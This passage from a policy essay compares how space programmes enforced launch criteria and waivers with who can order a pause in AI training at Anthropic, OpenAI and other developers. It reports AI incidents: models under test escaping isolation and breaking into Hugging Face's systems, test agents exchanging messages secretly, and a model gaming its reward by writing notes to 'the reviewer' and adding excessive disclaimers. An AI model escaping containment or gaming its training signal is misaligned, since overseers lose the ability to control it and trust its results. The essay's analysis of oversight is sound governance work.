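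The Senate and House versions of the bill are still pending (Smulison, *The Future of AI Regulation*) and will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Rep. Jay Obernolte's June draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), had a section against retaliation. But the FRONTIER Act, which he and Rep. Lori Trahan introduced in July, gave whistleblowers no way to report violations (ARI, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*). A newer draft, the SAFE AI Act, would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). It would not give that power to employees, who might be the first to see the need for a halt.

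In the meantime, an older law, Sarbanes-Oxley, may protect employees of listed AI companies who report securities or shareholder fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. It could cover an employee who reports that the company misled investors about its safety practices, but it would not cover one who simply thinks a model is dangerous.

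### European law

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. Once someone shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm at work, the employer must prove that it acted on other grounds. People can report internally or to the authorities, and can go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger to the public is imminent. But the directive protects people for reporting or disclosing a breach, so it does not cover shutting down a training run.

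An older European law, the 1989 framework directive on safety at work, comes closer. It requires employers to let workers take "appropriate steps" against a serious and imminent danger to themselves or other people, and forbids penalising them for it unless they acted carelessly. Legislators had factories and building sites in mind, and it is uncertain whether "other persons" could include the general public or whether halting a training run would count as an appropriate step. The provision also applies only when workers cannot reach their immediate superior. It might help an engineer who finds a model copying itself to outside computers and cannot reach her manager, but not one whose manager has told her to let the run continue.

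## Do written criteria hold under schedule pressure? Rocket launches

Engineers in a launch control room can call a halt as part of their job, without relying on a whistleblower law. The conditions that require a halt are written down long before launch day. The pressure to ignore them is heavy, because a missed launch costs money and everyone in the room has been working towards it for months. Written criteria have often held anyway. Where they failed, someone had usually granted an exception or treated an unclear answer as a yes, or no criterion covered the danger.

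### The launch decision

Launch commit criteria are written conditions that the rocket, the launch site and the weather must meet before launch. Each controller monitors some of these criteria. A controller who sees a violation calls a hold, which stops the countdown. If the team cannot solve the problem in time, it scrubs the launch, or calls it off for the day. Near the end of the countdown, the person running it polls the controllers, who each answer "go" or "no go".

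The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes a series of reviews that space shuttle launches also had to pass. Contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready, and several levels of NASA managers then reviewed the certificates. About two weeks before launch, a senior official from headquarters chaired the final review. A mission management team took charge 48 hours before launch and could still scrub it.

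A waiver is formal permission to proceed when a written safety condition is not met. Waivers were once routine. The National Academies' *Sensitivity of the Space Program to Weather Elements* reported in 1988 that NASA had issued an average of two per shuttle launch. It suggested that launch directors waived criteria in marginal conditions because nobody had measured the risks properly. It also warned that overcautious new criteria would force them to issue more waivers.

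NASA later became stricter about the weather. *Launch Commit Criteria and Background*, in a version for shuttle flights from 2009, states that the weather constraints "shall not be waived". Crews could not start filling the main fuel tank if the air temperature had averaged below 41.3°F over the previous 24 hours, or had dropped below 33°F at any point during that time. If the air became too cold later, the launch could go ahead only if a formula showed that the shuttle had warmed up again. The formula compared the heat lost during the cold spell with the heat gained since from warmer air and sunlight. Engineers had written this exception in advance, so nobody had to argue for it during a countdown.

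For lightning, the weather team needed "clear and convincing evidence" that conditions met the criteria, so missing data meant no launch. The launch director could hold for unstable weather even when every criterion was met. Officials could therefore use their discretion to stop a launch but not to allow one, just as reactor operators can shut down a reactor alone but not start one.

### Atlas-Centaur 67

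The demand for clear evidence made sense after the loss on 26 March 1987 of Atlas-Centaur 67, an uncrewed rocket carrying a military communications satellite. A rocket and its exhaust plume conduct electricity, so they can trigger lightning in clouds that would not produce it naturally. Roeder and McNamara write in *A Survey Of The Lightning Launch Commit Criteria* that this can happen in an electric field a hundred times weaker than natural lightning needs. Lightning had already struck Apollo 12 twice during its launch in 1969.

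The rules in 1987 prohibited launching close to a thunderstorm or observed lightning, or through cloud 5,000 feet thick if any part of it was at freezing temperature. According to The Space Review's *Weather and launch failures*, the weather made these conditions hard to check. A reconnaissance aircraft could not take off, lightning drove away the observation helicopters, and reports from passing aircraft conflicted. The Air Force weather officer finally said, "Okay, I'm go if you are."

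The weather officer's job was to report whether conditions met the criteria, not to vote, and the correct report would have been that nobody knew. It was also unclear who was in charge. The satellite was for the Navy, the Air Force had bought it, NASA had procured the rocket, and the manufacturer was calling the launch its own commercial operation. The people deciding were in several buildings, which made it harder to question a vague answer.

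The rocket triggered lightning 48 seconds after liftoff. The strike changed one word in its guidance computer's memory, and the rocket turned sharply and broke apart.

Accounts differ on whether the team broke a rule. The Los Angeles Times' *Four Lightning Bolts Linked to Electrical Failure on Rocket* reports that the head of the investigation said, before his board first met, that as far as he knew the team had broken no rule. Instruments had recorded a strike 17.8 miles from the pad 16 minutes before launch, but none within five miles. The Space Review argues that the existing rules were adequate and the team ignored them. Both accounts could be right if the launch met the rule on lightning but not the one on thick cloud.

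### Launches that the criteria stopped

When launch criteria work, the only result is a scrubbed launch, so looking at accidents alone would give a misleading picture of them. Roeder and McNamara report that the lightning rules had scrubbed nearly 5% of launches from Cape Canaveral and the neighbouring Kennedy Space Center, and delayed 35%. At about 30 launches a year, that is one or two scrubs annually. Each scrub cost between $150,000 and more than $1 million. By one estimate, the loss of Atlas-Centaur 67 cost $250 million, as much as 250 scrubs at $1 million each. As of their survey in the mid-2000s, no rocket launched under the rules written after that accident had triggered lightning.

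Many of these scrubs were probably false alarms. Weather Modification History's *Triggered Lightning Avoidance for Space Launches* explains that nobody could measure the electric field high above the pad from the ground, so the rules relied on cloud type and position, which led to a high rate of false alarms. NASA responded by flying aircraft with instruments into the clouds. The measurements let it relax several rules, including one on the anvil-shaped clouds that spread from thunderstorms. They also showed that the rules placed the edge of a cloud too far inward, and the launch ranges corrected this immediately.

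The lightning rules changed often, as AI developers' thresholds have, but in response to measurements rather than to difficulties with a particular launch. A panel of outside scientists advised on the changes, and anyone altering the shuttle's version first had to consult the office responsible for public safety at the launch range.

A weather officer's judgement prevented at least one failure that the procedures would have allowed. In November 1985 an Air Force team in California was preparing to launch a weather satellite. A balloon released three hours before launch had found acceptable winds, so a final balloon was optional. The weather officer warned that the winds were about to change and recommended releasing the final one. Colleagues protested that they already had enough data. The final balloon's data arrived 15 minutes before the planned launch and showed winds 18% beyond what the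 rocket could withstand. The Space Review says the launch would have failed and the officer later received a medal.

### The waived constraint on Challenger

On 27 January 1986, NASA scrubbed the launch of the shuttle Challenger because of high crosswinds. It launched the next morning, after a freezing night. Hot gas escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board. The managers and the schedule pressure were much the same on both days, but there was a written limit for crosswinds and none for the temperature of the joints.

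Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the segments of a booster. From December 1982 NASA classed the seal as having no reliable backup, meaning that one failure could destroy the shuttle. A headquarters official signed a waiver accepting this risk in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Two managers later told investigators that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, which the official denied.

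NASA had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings. When it did, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, calculated that the gas could eat away at most 0.090 inches. Tests showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about 5%. In June 1985 the engineers examined a joint from an April flight and found that its first ring had lost 0.171 inches and had never sealed. The second ring held, but the gas had damaged it too.

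Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, then imposed a launch constraint. Marshall defined a constraint as remaining in place until engineers had resolved the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude it would not occur on the next flight. The Rogers Commission found that Mulloy waived the constraint for every later flight, six in a row before Challenger.

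People disagreed about what the constraint required. Mulloy thought it meant presenting data at the readiness review showing that the damage was still within past experience. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, thought a constraint meant that nobody could launch until everyone agreed the problem was under control, but he had not realised that one applied. The managers running the shuttle programme did not know about the constraint either, although NASA's rules required Marshall to tell them.

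The constraint then disappeared from the records. In December Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem while Thiokol's engineers were still looking for a solution. Russell explained to the commission, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, Marshall's records listed the problem as closed, which Mulloy said was a mistake. Challenger therefore flew without any record of a constraint or a waiver.

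The underlying weakness was that Mulloy, who was responsible for having the boosters ready to fly, could lift his own halt without the agreement of anyone outside the project.

### Having to prove that it was unsafe

On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer, the lowest temperature on any previous flight. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, though he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the existing criteria, and that the change might mean waiting until April.

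Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. One of them told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then recommended launching. Lund later explained, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," whereas contractors normally had to prove that they were.

This reversal mattered because the evidence was suggestive but far from conclusive. The managers looked only at flights with O-ring damage, which had occurred in both warm and cool conditions. When the commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the case, since the commission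 chose its dividing line after seeing the results. The pattern was still a good reason to doubt that a much colder launch was safe, but it could not prove that the seals would fail, because every earlier shuttle had come back.

Other decisions in those hours depended on how NASA had written its criteria. Conditions at sea were outside the limits for recovering the boosters, but those limits were only advisory, and the programme manager decided to proceed. In the morning, an inspection team measured about 8°F on part of the right-hand booster but did not report it, because no criterion covered surface temperatures.

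The launch director, Gene Thomas, could have stopped the launch but knew nothing of the dispute. He told the Rogers Commission that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known. The commission also noted, in its chapter "The Silent Safety Program", that nobody had invited a safety representative to the telephone conference.

### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying how NASA came to accept the damaged O-rings. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* came out on the tenth anniversary of the accident, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Vaughan called the process the normalisation of deviance. It repeats a cycle:

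1. Engineers find something that the design does not allow, such as a scorched O-ring.
2. They formally record it as a possible danger.
3. They analyse it and find a safety margin that seems to cover it.
4. Managers accept the risk, and damage of that kind becomes part of what they expect.
5. The shuttle returns safely, and engineers judge the next damage against this new standard.

A NASA history volume (2006) summarises Vaughan's view that ambitious goals and tight resources had turned the agency's technical culture into a "culture of production", which valued efficiency, hierarchy and following rules. On this account, managers' idea of an acceptable flight had shifted in small steps, none of which had to be reckless, and they did not knowingly take unacceptable risks with the crew's lives.

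Critics mainly object that Vaughan's explanation excuses the managers too easily. Marshall broke the rule requiring it to report the constraint, and some engineers never came to see the damage as normal. Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol wrote in July 1985 of his "very real fear" of losing a flight. His colleague Robert Ebeling thought the company should stop shipping boosters until it had solved the problem, but admitted that he had not told the right people. Vaughan's theory explains the managers' comfort with the damage better than it explains their decision to overrule engineers who were worried about it.

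The process is also easier to recognise after an accident. Engineers have to learn from experience, and some unexpected results are harmless, but safe flights are weak evidence about rare disasters. Even if every launch had a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe launches in a row would be 38%. Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette.

### Columbia and the unreviewed waivers

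Vaughan saw the same process in the loss of the shuttle Columbia. NASA's specifications did not allow the external fuel tank to shed foam that could damage the shuttle, but foam came off on most flights, and managers came to treat it as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters. NASA gave engineers until after the next launch to explain it, and kept flying. In January 2003 foam struck Columbia's left wing during launch. The shuttle broke up as it returned on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

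After the strike, engineers asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, and managers turned them down. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had again been expected to prove that the situation was unsafe. They could not prove it without the photographs.

The board also found that NASA had waived its requirements for 3,233 parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and that more than 36% of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. A permanent waiver can remain in force after the evidence for it no longer holds, because no one has to defend it again. If a waiver covers only one flight, someone must at least decide whether to renew it before the next.

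### Independent engineers and formal dissent

The board wanted to take the power to grant waivers away from the managers responsible for the schedule. It recommended an independent technical authority, funded from outside the shuttle programme, that would control the safety requirements and decide on every waiver. NASA created one and later reorganised it around senior engineers at its centres, whose line of authority is separate from that of the project managers. NASA also adopted a formal dissent process that lets staff take an objection up through successive levels of management.

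The shuttle's return to regular flights in July 2006 tested these changes. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety declined to endorse the launch of Discovery because foam could still come off parts of the tank. Michael Griffin, the NASA administrator, overruled them. They did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew safely. Unlike in 1986, the objection reached the person making the decision, but it did not stop the launch.

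The shuttle's safety record after Columbia cannot show whether the reforms worked. NASA flew 22 more missions without losing a crew, but it had lost only two crews in the first 113. Even at that earlier rate, it would have had about a two in three chance of flying 22 missions safely.

Boeing's Starliner capsule developed helium leaks and thruster failures while taking two astronauts to the space station in June 2024. Boeing thought it could bring them home safely, but NASA decided to return the capsule empty, and it landed without harm. Managers seem to have required proof of safety and halted when they didn't get it. But NASA's investigation, published in February 2026, criticised leadership and decision-making as well as the hardware. It found that disagreements over how to bring the crew home had led to unprofessional conduct. A formal right to dissent evidently did not make disagreement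 easy, even when the cautious side won.

### SpaceX launches after a refusal

At Challenger, the person who wanted to fly could also grant the waiver. SpaceX needed a waiver from a regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), before it launched SN8, a prototype of its Starship rocket, in December 2020. *SpaceX lacked FAA approval for launch that ended in fireball* (Levin and Bachman, 2021) reports that the company asked to exceed the maximum allowed risk to the public. The FAA refused, and SpaceX launched anyway. The concern was that the blast wave from an explosion might harm people some distance away. SN8 exploded on landing, but nobody was hurt and there were no reports of damage outside the site.

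SpaceX staff had ignored a warning because they "assumed that the inspector did not have the latest information", according to documents quoted by Futurism. In a letter quoted by The Independent, the FAA wrote that the company's risk analysis appeared to have been "hastily developed to meet a launch window". SpaceX complained that the FAA's software was sometimes inaccurate or too cautious. The company may have been right, but it had already asked for an exception and been refused.

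SpaceNews reported that the FAA suspended any testing at the site that could affect public safety until it had approved SpaceX's corrective actions, and that from March 2021 the company's licence allowed these test flights only with an FAA safety inspector present. The inspector's presence made it harder for staff to assume that the regulator was out of date.

Later disputes suggest that the FAA's penalties are too small to change the decision on launch day. The FAA (2024) proposed fining SpaceX $633,009 for alleged licence violations at two launches in 2023. One alleged violation was skipping a readiness poll two hours before launch. Space Explored's *SpaceX claims the FAA did not stop it from breaking regulations* (2024) reports SpaceX's reply that no regulation required the poll and that the FAA had had plenty of time to approve a minor change. At the other launch, SpaceX received a letter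 during the countdown telling it to stand down, according to Payload.

The proposed fines average about $317,000 per launch, within the range Roeder and McNamara gave for the cost of a single scrub. A company comparing only those two costs would have little reason to wait. A licence suspension would cost the company far more, but the FAA has discretion over whether to impose one, as the nuclear regulator does over reactor limits. Three of the five Starships launched in 2025 exploded unexpectedly in flight, and two of them scattered debris over busy air routes. ProPublica found that the FAA did not seek to suspend the Starship licence.

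### The officer who can destroy the rocket

A range safety officer has traditionally decided whether to stop a rocket after liftoff. This officer works for the launch range, not the mission, and is responsible for protecting people on the ground. Analysts set limits around the planned flight path before launch. If the rocket crosses them, the officer sends a command to destroy it, whatever it is carrying, and does not need the mission team's consent.

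The range safety officer sent a destruct command to Atlas-Centaur 67 about 12 seconds after it swerved, but The Space Review says the rocket probably never received it and broke up by itself. After Challenger broke apart, the range safety officer destroyed its two boosters, which were still flying. Officers also sent destruct commands to Atlas rockets in 1991 and 1992 after their upper stages spun out of control, according to The Space Review.

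Computers are taking over this job. Since 2017 SpaceX's Falcon 9 has used an onboard system that compares the rocket's position with limits loaded before launch and destroys the rocket if it crosses them. This removes any hesitation by the officer, but the equipment still has to work. On Starship's first full test flight, in April 2023, the system set off its explosives, but the rocket tumbled for about 40 seconds before it broke up.

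The destruct rule probably holds partly because the officer has no stake in the mission, whereas the people who argued for setting aside the commit criteria wanted to launch. But the two decisions also differ in other ways. A rocket that has left its corridor has usually failed already, so destroying it sacrifices little. The signal is clear, and the officer has only seconds to act. NASA's managers in 1986 had to decide on ambiguous evidence whether to delay a launch that might have gone well, and they had all night to persuade themselves to go ahead.

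The lightning criteria are a fairer comparison, because they also involve uncertain evidence before launch. Military weather officers with no launch of their own at stake apply them, and they have led to about one launch in 20 being scrubbed. But the weather officer for Atlas-Centaur 67 was also independent, and still left the decision to people who wanted to launch. The later rules kept that independence and also require clear evidence that conditions are safe, so an officer who is unsure can no longer answer "go".

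## Who inside an AI developer can order a pause?

A range safety officer can destroy a rocket without asking the people who built it. No leading AI developer is known to have given anyone as independent the power to halt a training run. At Anthropic and OpenAI, executives decide whether to halt training, and the boards can step in under some conditions. The most independent body at either company, a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, can clearly halt releases, but its power over training is less certain.

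The authority to order a pause needs to cover testing as well as release, because a model can do damage before it is released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Anthropic's policy leaves the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. After the company's experts draft a risk report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it, the two executives make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or release plans that depend on it. The officer must also approve relevant training and deployment decisions, and decides how to interpret the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the post dates from the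 policy's first version. In 2024 Anthropic gave it to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, so the person checking the research also helped to lead it.

The policy does not specify what happens if the two executives disagree. Suppose that each of them, judging separately, would halt 60% of dangerous training runs and 10% of safe ones. If either can order a halt alone, they would stop 84% of the dangerous runs and 19% of the safe ones, compared with only 36% and 1% if both must agree to halt. The gap between the two rules would be smaller in practice, because two colleagues reading the same report tend to make the same mistakes. The policy most naturally reads as requiring both to approve before work goes ahead, which would give each a veto. But an officer who depends on the chief executive for the job may hesitate to use it.

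Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors, normally learn of a decision after the executives have made it. A risk report needs approval from both only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' models. An extra check is sensible here because a company under competitive pressure will find that argument tempting. The policy does not specify who decides whether a report relies on it heavily enough to require their approval.

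Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that a model it uses only internally poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, so review of these models can come late. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers, but a critical review does not require anyone to stop.

Mowshowitz says the officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each veto big advances in capability. He thinks the arrangement still depends on trusting Anthropic, because the company can change the policy at any time.

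### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior safety staff, reviews whether a model's safeguards are good enough. It can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections, but the company's leadership makes the final decision.

The Safety and Security Committee sits above the leadership. In 2024 OpenAI gave it the authority, along with the full board, to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee's position became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business as a for-profit company under the control of its nonprofit parent. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, attached conditions in exchange for not objecting. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review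 of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) set out largely the same terms:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and its chair may not sit on the company's board. The chair can attend that board's meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
- It can require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
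- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.

The committee can therefore stop a release even if it meets every written condition, as a launch director can stop a launch when the weather is unstable. OpenAI would also find this power harder to withdraw than an ordinary company promise. The nonprofit must notify the California attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

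The agreement is less clear about training. Its halt wording mentions only releases, but it also promises the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. Those actions could include a training run. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has published neither the contract containing this right nor its view of which decisions count as safety decisions.

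The campaign also found that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with California's SB 53, leaves out the duty to stop developing a model that reaches critical capability and the Safety Advisory Group's role in judging thresholds. Both are in the older Preparedness Framework. An engineer who refused to keep developing such a model would therefore struggle to argue that continuing broke the framework that the law enforces.

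### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Less is public about the other developers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared 12 companies' policies as of that December. Google DeepMind and Meta had conditions for halting both development and deployment, while xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had them only for deployment. Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if the company could not reduce the risk.

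These policies describe the conditions for a halt in more detail than they describe who would order it. Google DeepMind refers decisions to internal governance bodies and Meta refers them to a leadership team, so managers decide at both. At OpenAI, an agreement with a state attorney general protects a body that can order a halt, but no such agreement protects one at the other three developers.

| Who | Appointed by | Can halt alone? | Who can overrule | Controls restart? | Public record of use |
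|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board appoints the chief executive; the policy does not specify who appoints the officer | Together, yes; unclear if they disagree | The board, by replacing the chief executive | Not specified | Risk reports, with redactions |
| Anthropic's board and trust | The trust elects some directors | Either can withhold approval when marginal risk is central | Not specified | Not specified | No known refusal |
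| OpenAI's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The company's board appoints the chief executive | Yes | The committee, on releases | Apparently, for training | Company announcements |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board | Yes, for releases; unclear for training | The nonprofit's board could change its powers after giving notice | Yes, for releases it has halted | Two delays, disclosed in court |

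The authority to restart is the least defined of these powers. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed its suspended research workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume, but in its account it does not identify who decided. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. Somebody would still have to judge whether the documentation was good enough. After a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the person who judges whether it can restart works for the regulator, but at an AI developer that person would probably work for the company.

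### Boards that staff can defeat

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit used its strongest power by dismissing the chief executive, Sam Altman. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist and a director, had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back in five days. Sutskever later testified that he supported Altman's return to save the company from destruction (Fortune, 2026). Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman lost their seats.

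The directors had acted over Altman's candour, not over a training run, and a two-week pause would give employees much less reason to revolt. The episode is therefore weak evidence that a board could not order a pause, but better evidence that a board needs its staff's cooperation and that directors who use their authority can face personal consequences.

Reviewers also cannot stop a model that never reaches them. According to AI Directory, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against the company that Altman had falsely told her a new model did not need to go before a safety board. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, described a model that bypassed the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release. In TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she says the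 model was not very risky but that the company needed to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful.

This was testimony in a hostile lawsuit, and under questioning Campbell agreed that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. But an exception that does no harm at the time can still do lasting damage, as the shuttle waivers did, because people learn from it that they can skip the review.

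### Delays that did happen

The same trial produced the best evidence that the Safety and Security Committee has real power. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and had met no resistance. It had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. Asking for information is easier than issuing a veto and may have the same effect. But outsiders learned of the two formal requests only because of the lawsuit, and they still do not know which models were involved or what the concerns were.

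Safety staff also seem to have delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The model had become more persistent in completing its tasks, and OpenAI's researchers worried that it might take unauthorised actions. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) quotes the head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI presented the delay as its own decision, not an order from the committee. The case shows that a safety team's objection can prevail when the leadership is willing to listen, and Altman was publicly calling for the industry to slow down at the time. It doesn't test whether an objection can prevail when the leadership rejects it.

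Several people who might have called for a pause have left OpenAI. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios) lists the departures of Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor as head of safety systems; Joshua Achiam, who had led work on the company's mission; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

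These departures are ambiguous evidence, since people leave for many reasons and none of these four is known to have left because managers overruled them. Repeated turnover would still weaken a safety team, because a newcomer has less standing to hold up a launch. But the threat of leaving may be the strongest power safety staff have. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers if it had not paused some of its work in August. If he is right, employees influenced that decision without formal authority, much as they had influenced Altman's return.

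### Engineers, safety teams or directors

The main argument for letting on-call engineers order a pause is speed. The attack on Hugging Face took a weekend and involved more than 17,000 actions, so even an emergency committee meeting might have come too late. Engineers are also the first to see the alerts. Since August, OpenAI has expected the safety, security and research staff who receive its most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can quickly rule out a real problem.

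But engineers can see a signal without understanding it. As early as May, one OpenAI team noticed agents from supposedly separate test environments exchanging messages. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation that later led to the attack, and advised that stopping it "was not required". Not For Private Gain cites both as signs that the company could have prevented the incident. They look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, though the second was an explicit decision to continue. Engineers are also often junior, and would face the same lopsided blame as anyone else for halting an expensive run over a false alarm. A reactor operator deciding whether to halt has a licence, a legal duty and years of practice on simulators.

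A central safety team is better placed to interpret the evidence because it can compare one run with others and knows which tests a model might have learned to pass without being safe. But the chief executive controls the team's budget and its leader's career. OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, and even if it did not fire her for objecting to a launch, her successors cannot be sure of that.

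Directors have less to fear from the chief executive, but they know less and meet less often. OpenAI's committee had four members, all part-time, when Fortune (2025) described it. Company leaders brief it on safety tests, so it depends for information on the people it may have to stop. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee has its own staff. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee heard about the earlier escapes before the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible.

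The committee is also less independent than the agreement suggests. As of September 2026, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, and OpenAI had until late October to find a second director who would serve only the nonprofit. *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (CalMatters, 2025) reports that OpenAI did not reply when asked how it would preserve the nonprofit's independence. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the for-profit company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so this may have been loose wording, but it is an odd description of a body that can veto releases.

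Speed matters most when a model is doing something dangerous, and an engineer can usually undo a short halt easily. Independence matters more than speed when deciding whether to suspend a major programme for months, because there is time for a meeting and the pressure from investors will be greatest.

### Auditors and protected officers

Internal audit, which banks and other large companies already use, could keep directors better informed. Internal auditors work inside the company but report to the board instead of the managers whose work they check. The governance researcher Jonas Schuett argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that such a team could find risk controls that are written down but not followed, give directors more accurate information about the danger, and receive reports from whistleblowers. He concedes that audits slow work down, that senior managers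 can gain influence over the auditors, and that the auditors must be able to recognise bad practices. Recognising them is hard when the developers themselves are unsure which tests to trust.

As a narrower outside check, Anthropic commissions a third party about once a year to review whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the right executives approved a run without considering whether they should have approved it.

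Another proposal is to protect the safety officer's job, as European data-protection law does for data protection officers. They report to the highest level of management, and the company may not instruct them on how to do the job or dismiss or penalise them for doing it. An AI developer could add a rule that only the board, or a body such as Anthropic's trust, may remove its safety officer. This would address the most obvious threat, dismissal by managers, but managers could still cut the officer's staff or leave them out of meetings. Data protection officers also have less power, since they only advise and monitor. An officer who could halt a training run could make far more expensive mistakes, so directors would need some way to remove one who used that power badly. Someone would then have to judge whether a particular halt was bad or merely unwelcome, which is the same problem Dekker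 raises about just culture.

### Whether a safety veto makes others careless

Some people object to any separate safety veto because it may let everyone else stop caring about safety. A research lead who knows an officer will check the run may focus on making it succeed and leave safety to the officer. The officer, who is further from the work, may assume the lead would have mentioned anything serious.

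An invented example shows how much a research lead would have to relax before adding an officer with a separate veto made the company less safe. The lead alone would halt 60% of dangerous runs, and the officer alone would halt 40%, because they know less about each run. If the two judge independently and the lead stays just as careful, together they halt 76%. If the lead relaxes and halts only 40%, the total is 64%, still more than the lead would halt alone. If the lead's share falls to 20%, the total is 52%, and the company would be safer without the officer.

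The objection is therefore a reason to keep the lead responsible, but not necessarily to do without the officer. A developer could require the lead to state in writing why a run is safe before the officer sees it, as NASA's contractors had to certify their parts before a launch review. The developer could also involve the officer from the start. Woods, who advised the Columbia inquiry, wanted safety organisations to be independent of managers but closely involved in daily operations, because a safety team that sees only finished plans usually arrives too late to change them.

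## How AI developers stopped work in 2026

Between them, Anthropic and OpenAI have described six halts to their work in 2026, all of them partial. In their accounts of the first five, the companies attribute the decisions only to "we", so outsiders don't know which of the people with pause authority used it.

| When | Developer | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | One training run, which went back three days | Until staff had changed the faulty tasks |
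| April | Anthropic | Changes to training environments | About a month |
| Before July | OpenAI | Staff access to a long-running model | Not disclosed |
| July and August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its newest models | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run |
| After the July incidents | Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks, longer for some environments |
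| September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use by its newest models | Until 1 October |

### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

In February Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview by reinforcement learning when staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company returned to a copy of the model saved three days earlier, before it had learned these habits, changed the tasks and continued training.

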